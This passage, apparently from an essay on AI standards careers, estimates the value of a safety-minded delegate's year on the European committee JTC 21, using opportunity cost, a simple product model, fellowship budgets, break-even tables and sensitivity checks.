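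Secrecy is a problem even when the employer supports strict rules. A tester at an institute may know of an attack that they cannot describe in a public standard. The Canadian institute recommends openness about the purpose and method of an evaluation but would withhold details that could help an attacker or let developers train on the test questions. A delegate can likewise write a clause that requires protection against a general type of attack without explaining how to carry it out.

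Someone who wants to combine a job with standards drafting should ask, before accepting the job, for written agreement that they can take part in a committee, speak for themselves and spend a stated number of days on it. Without this agreement, combining the two could take less time but also remove most of the value of having a safety-minded person on the committee.

### Who gives up the least

The best delegate is sometimes a weaker drafter, because the stronger one could prevent much more harm elsewhere. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a machine learning researcher could prevent 3 units of harm in JTC 21 or 9 in a lab, while a test engineer could prevent 2 in JTC 21 or 1 in a lab. The researcher is better at both jobs, but together they prevent 11 units if the researcher goes to the lab and the engineer joins the committee, compared with 4 the other way round.

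Test engineers from medicine, aviation or space often have the smallest opportunity cost, because they may lack the machine learning experience that a lab or institute wants, and many work for companies that already treat standards work as part of the job. They also know how to write a procedure that another laboratory can repeat, which JTC 21 badly needs. The main risk is that their employer wants a particular result.

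For lawyers, the opportunity cost of standards work depends on the legislative calendar. A lawyer who can realistically influence a bill should usually work on that, because the law will set the limits for later standards. Between bills, working on a standards committee may be a good use of their time, especially if they work on definitions and exceptions. They could also work at the EU's AI Office, which is often counted as a safety institute and whose staff help assess the draft standards.

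Researchers who could get a post at a leading lab or at the British institute usually give up the most by joining a standards committee. For most of them, a full year in JTC 21 would be a mistake. A week spent writing a sound test protocol could still be worthwhile if an experienced delegate is ready to submit and defend it. The researcher would then do the technical work, which is the hardest part to find someone for, and the delegate would handle the meetings.

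For citizens of small EU countries, the opportunity cost of standards work depends on where else they can work. GovInsider notes that British security clearance can exclude experts who have not lived in the UK for long, and not everybody can move to London or San Francisco. A job that someone cannot take does not count towards the opportunity cost. Their own country's mirror committee may have no one else who understands AI testing, and they can do much of the work from home. A software tester in Tallinn or Ljubljana whose employer allows one day a week for standards gives up very little by joining.

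## A worked estimate for one delegate-year

The software tester in Tallinn gives up very little by joining a committee, but whether that is worthwhile also depends on how much they would change. A simple product estimates this for one year:

expected surviving changes = m × n × a × s

Here m is the number of changes the delegate proposes. As in the earlier formula, n is the chance that nobody else would propose a given change, a is the chance that the group adopts it, and s is the chance that it survives. Spelling corrections don't count as changes, and a proposal the group weakens counts only in part. The safety effect of each change, e, has no assigned value because no data determine it.

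Most of the inputs below are assumed, and the rest are either observed (somebody recorded them) or inferred from a record of something similar. Nobody appears to have published an estimate like this for a standards delegate. The closest figures for the input *a* are the IETF's publication rates of 5.5 per cent for individual drafts without a well-known author and 47 per cent for working-group drafts. These rates are for whole documents, so they give only a rough range. The estimate leaves out votes because a delegate in a small country would very rarely change the result of a ballot.

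### Hours and money

The workload of consumer representatives is a rough guide to a delegate's. In 2023, 65 of them took part in 225 technical bodies and sent in 401 sets of comments, according to ANEC's *Annual Review 2023-2024* (2024). ANEC took part in 866 meetings, according to CEN-CENELEC's summary of the same report, *ANEC Annual Review 2023/2024* (2024). That is about 6 sets of comments and 13 meetings per representative, or fewer meetings if ANEC's staff attended some of them. If each meeting takes four hours plus four hours of preparation, and each set of comments takes two days, a representative spends about 200 hours a year on this work, or 27 working days.

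JTC 21 has been moving faster than most committees, so the part-time expert below works one day a week, or 44 days (330 hours) a year.

Fellowships cover only part of this. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Osimanti and colleagues, 2023) reports that StandICT's eighth funding round gave €349,878 to 39 people. A companion report by Muscella and colleagues on the ninth round lists 41 successful applications worth about €374,000 and mentions a limit of €60,000 per person across all rounds. The average award in both rounds was about €9,000.

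If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, a working day costs €455 and one day a week costs €20,000 a year, excluding travel. The Copenhagen plenary, the Delft workshop and the London comment meeting took 12 days. If each journey costs €300 and a hotel and meals cost €200 a day, attending all three in person would cost €3,300. That would leave €5,700 of an average fellowship, enough for about 12 days of work. Delegates could join the Delft and London meetings online, which would save more than half the travel money.

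Fellows could also displace other safety-minded applicants, since StandICT turned down 31 of 70 eligible applications in the eighth round and 29 of 70 in the ninth. But only about one fellowship in six was for AI, so the next applicant would probably have worked on something else, and the estimate includes no discount for displacement.

### A part-time expert who joins at the enquiry

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
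|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed (m) | 4 | 8 | 16 | Inferred from one newcomer |
| Nobody else would propose it (n) | 20% | 40% | 70% | Assumed |
| The group adopts it (a) | 5% | 20% | 40% | Inferred loosely from the IETF |
| It survives (s) | 50% | 80% | 95% | Assumed |

The middle value for m is Marečková's total of one definition and seven enquiry comments. The value of n is below half because trade unions, consumer groups and national committees read the same draft at this stage. Survival is high because few stages remain and the Commission has assessed the text once.

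- Low: 4 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.02
- Middle: 8 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.51
- High: 16 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 4.3

In the middle case, the expert makes 3.2 proposals that nobody else would have made. The group adopts 0.64 of them on average, and 0.51 reach the final text. If the proposals succeed or fail independently, there is a 59 per cent chance that the year's work adds nothing.

A group of comparable experts offers a weak check. Small Business Standards' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 75 experts and highlights four technical achievements. In one, the organisation says its written input changed requirements and test parameters in EN 13794, a standard for breathing apparatus used in escapes. At 0.51 changes each, 75 experts would secure 38 changes, and four of those could well be notable enough to highlight. At 0.02 each, they would secure 1.5, which looks too low for experts like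 these. But the organisation chose the examples and assessed its own influence, without subtracting what others would have done.

### A full-time expert in a thinly staffed country

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed (m) | 15 | 40 | 80 | Assumed: ten in each of four drafts in the middle case |
| Nobody else would propose it (n) | 30% | 50% | 80% | Assumed, with some evidence of shortages |
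| The group adopts it (a) | 10% | 25% | 45% | Inferred loosely from the IETF |
| It survives (s) | 40% | 60% | 85% | Assumed |

Following four drafts is realistic for a full-time expert. Small Business Standards' *Experts Activities Report 2024* (2025) lists 68 experts who followed 364 projects, an average of more than five each, though they probably did not study every project closely.

In some countries, few people comment on drafts. The Lithuanian standards body's public page for the quality management draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows no comments after its consultation closed, while the page for the British equivalent, BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence*, shows 23. Lithuanian committee members may have commented through another channel. The absence of public comments is also little evidence of whether a German or Dutch expert would have raised the same point, so the estimate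 uses 50 per cent for n in the middle case rather than 90.

The delegate's subject can raise n further. JTC 21 was "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness, according to a notice on StandICT.eu, so n may be near the high value for an expert who can design robustness tests.

Someone who joins at the working draft can write the first version of a clause, which should raise a. But the clause then has to get through more stages, so s is lower than for someone who joins at the enquiry stage. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its observers help catch flaws early that would otherwise lead to refusals or further revisions, and that such flaws were common when it relied on outside consultants. Catching them early should make a late refusal less likely.

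- Low: 15 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.18
- Middle: 40 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 3.0
- High: 80 × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.85 = 24.5

These figures assume the year starts when the expert gets access to the documents. An expert who waited nine months, as one non-profit delegate did, would have three months left in the first calendar year and would secure about 0.75 changes in the middle case.

Some nominated experts do less than even the low case assumes. The *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, from the Indian standards body BIS, marks several as having given no further response. Their participation has zero value, though it also took very little of their time.

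### The editor of a central standard

For an editor, m is the number of safety-relevant decisions on other people's comments that could reasonably go either way. The value of n depends on whether the runner-up for the post would have made a different decision that nobody corrected.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open safety decisions (m) | 20 | 60 | 120 | Inferred from 1,288 observed comments |
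| The runner-up would have decided differently (n) | 5% | 15% | 40% | Assumed |
| The group accepts the decision (a) | 60% | 80% | 95% | Assumed |
| It survives (s) | 50% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |

The middle value for m is based on a guess that about 5 per cent of the comments on prEN 18286 are open safety decisions. The value of a is lower than the 95 per cent in the earlier model of a comment meeting because colleagues are more likely to challenge decisions that cost companies money.

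- Low: 20 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.3
- Middle: 60 × 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 5.0
- High: 120 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 41

Few newcomers can get such a post in their first year, but experts for interest groups do get them eventually. In 2024, the 68 experts of Small Business Standards held 21 posts as chairs, vice-chairs, convenors, project leaders or editors. If a full-time expert has a one in five chance of becoming an editor next year, that chance adds only about 0.4 changes (one fifth of the difference between 5.0 and 3.0).

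### How valuable one change has to be

Let a year in the delegate's best alternative job be worth 1, after subtracting what the runner-up for that job would have achieved. Standards work is the better choice if one surviving change is worth more than:

break-even value = share of the year spent on standards / expected surviving changes

| Delegate | Share of the year | Break-even, low case | Middle case | High case |
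|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time expert at the enquiry | 0.2 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Full-time expert at the working draft | 1 | 5.6 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Full-time editor | 1 | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In the middle case, each surviving change by the part-time expert has to do as much good as 86 working days in the alternative job. The figure is 73 days for the full-time expert and 44 for the editor. Both sides of the comparison have to include later effects, such as the years a clause stays in force or other people's use of a testing tool.

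The same clause can pass this test for one person and fail it for another. The machine learning researcher in the earlier example could prevent 9 units of harm in a lab. If the researcher also secured three changes, each would have to prevent 3 units to justify a full year in the committee. The test engineer could prevent only 1 unit in a lab, so each change would need to prevent a third of a unit. A clause that makes hundreds of providers run a sound test might meet either threshold, but a tidier definition would probably prevent too little harm to meet even the lower one.

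A funder can make the comparison in money. Excluding travel, and again using middle values, one surviving change costs about €39,000 with the part-time expert, €33,000 with the full-time expert and €20,000 with the editor. The alternative is then whatever else the money could buy, which may be very different from what the delegate could do with the time.

### One day a week

The part-time expert already works one day a week. Suppose the full-time expert cuts back to the same amount and follows one draft instead of four. The number of proposals falls from 40 to 10, and the chance of adoption falls from 25 to 20 per cent because the expert misses some meetings:

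10 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.60

That is a fifth of the full-time result for a fifth of the time, so the break-even value stays at 0.33. The same reductions give 0.04 changes in the low case and 4.9 in the high case, and their break-even values are also unchanged.

Part-time work becomes more attractive if it takes less than a fifth of a year away from the main job. If a third of the work overlaps with the main job, as in Anna's case, it takes away 0.13 of a year and the break-even value drops to 0.22. If the expert misses so many meetings that the chance of adoption falls to 10 per cent, the break-even value rises to 0.44, even with this overlap.

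Editing can fit around other work while a document is small. Enrico Panai, an eighth-round fellow in Muscella and colleagues' report, edited a JTC 21 project on how AI systems nudge people's behaviour, chaired a fortnightly meeting and attended other task groups. Lauriane Aufrant, another fellow, led two JTC 21 projects and was a main or core contributor to two international ones.

Work on a central standard is harder to combine with another job. Only five or six weeks passed between the close of the enquiry on prEN 18286 and the London meeting. An editor working one day a week would have had at most six days for 1,288 comments, or about two minutes for each. If the editor could instead use the year's 44 days at any time, the comments would take 26 and the meeting 5, leaving 13 for the rest of the year.

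| Delegate working one day a week | Expected surviving changes | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at the enquiry | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Expert at the working draft | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Editor who saves up the days | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Editor who spreads the days evenly | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The last two rows assume that the editor keeps either half or a tenth of a full-time editor's influence. Both fractions are guesses, but an editor clearly needs an employer who will release them for several weeks at a time.

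### Which input matters most

In the next table, each input in turn goes from its low to its high value while the other three stay at their middle values.

| Input | Part-time expert (middle 0.51) | Full-time expert (middle 3.0) | Editor (middle 5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed (m) | 0.26 to 1.0 | 1.1 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 10 |
| Nobody else would do it (n) | 0.26 to 0.90 | 1.8 to 4.8 | 1.7 to 13 |
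| Adoption (a) | 0.13 to 1.0 | 1.2 to 5.4 | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| Survival (s) | 0.32 to 0.61 | 2.0 to 4.3 | 3.6 to 6.5 |

Adoption matters most for the part-time expert, who should therefore spend more time finding supporters for a few comments than writing more. For an editor, the result depends mainly on n, and so on who would otherwise have held the post. Taking it in place of a company nominee who would have rejected strict tests could be worth several times the middle estimate.

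For the full-time expert, the number of proposals has the largest effect, just ahead of adoption. But if the expert doubled that number, each proposal would get less preparation, and colleagues might start to skim them.

The uncertainty about e is wider than any of these ranges. In a clause, requiring providers to test for a dangerous failure could easily be worth a hundred times as much as asking them to describe their approach. Better data on comments would improve the estimate, but a delegate can gain more by choosing the right clause.

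### When middle values mislead

The calculation multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the inputs are uncorrelated. They probably are correlated, because a more obvious correction is both easier to get adopted and more likely to occur to someone else.

Suppose 20 of the full-time expert's 40 proposals are obvious corrections, with an n of 10 per cent and an a of 45 per cent. The other 20 are unusual safety tests, with an n of 90 per cent and an a of 5 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 25 per cent, but the result is much lower:

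(20 × 0.10 × 0.45 + 20 × 0.90 × 0.05) × 0.60 = 1.1

The expert secures 1.1 changes instead of 3.0, and the break-even value rises from 0.33 to 0.93. This is the most serious weakness in the middle estimates because it could make standards work look almost three times as productive as it is.

Other correlations raise the result. An expert who writes clearly may make more proposals and also get a larger share of them adopted. If the expert is equally likely to be weak (20 proposals and 10 per cent adoption) or strong (60 proposals and 40 per cent), the average is 3.9 changes instead of 3.0. A funder could start with a short grant and renew it only for strong experts.

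The low and high cases are also more extreme than they look. If each input independently had a one in ten chance of reaching its high value, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 10,000.

A different problem arises when a few changes account for most of the value. Suppose 19 out of 20 surviving changes are each worth 0.02 of a year in the alternative job, and the twentieth is worth 10 years. The average is 0.52, well above the full-time expert's break-even value of 0.33, but a typical change is worth far less than that. An expert who secures three changes a year has about a one in seven chance of securing a 10-year change. In the other six years out of seven, the alternative job would have been much more valuable.

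Companies are likely to fight hardest against the changes that matter most. If the most valuable proposals are only a tenth as likely to be accepted as the others, the expected value of the year falls from about 1.6 alternative years to 0.2. An argument for a seat based on the chance of securing one very important clause therefore needs a separate estimate of that chance, rather than the acceptance rate for ordinary comments.

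### A delegate with negative value

Suppose a part-time delegate files 30 weak reconsideration requests before a 35-hour meeting with a full agenda. At ten minutes each, these take five hours and displace 30 requests from other people. As in the earlier model, 30 per cent of the displaced requests would have succeeded. If a third of those nine would have improved safety, the standard loses three safety improvements.

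The delegate wins 5 per cent of their own requests, or 1.5, and nobody else would have proposed 40 per cent of those. If 80 per cent of all adopted changes survive, the result is:

(1.5 × 0.40 − 3) × 0.80 = −1.9

The standard ends up with 1.9 fewer good changes, and the delegate has also lost the time. Assigning a higher value to each change makes the loss larger. If the group had time to hear every request, the same delegate would have added about 0.5 changes.

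Filing fewer requests removes most of the harm. If the best five account for 1.2 of the delegate's 1.5 expected successes, filing only those brings the result close to zero. To do better, the delegate would have to settle some of the five with the editor beforehand, so they take up no meeting time.
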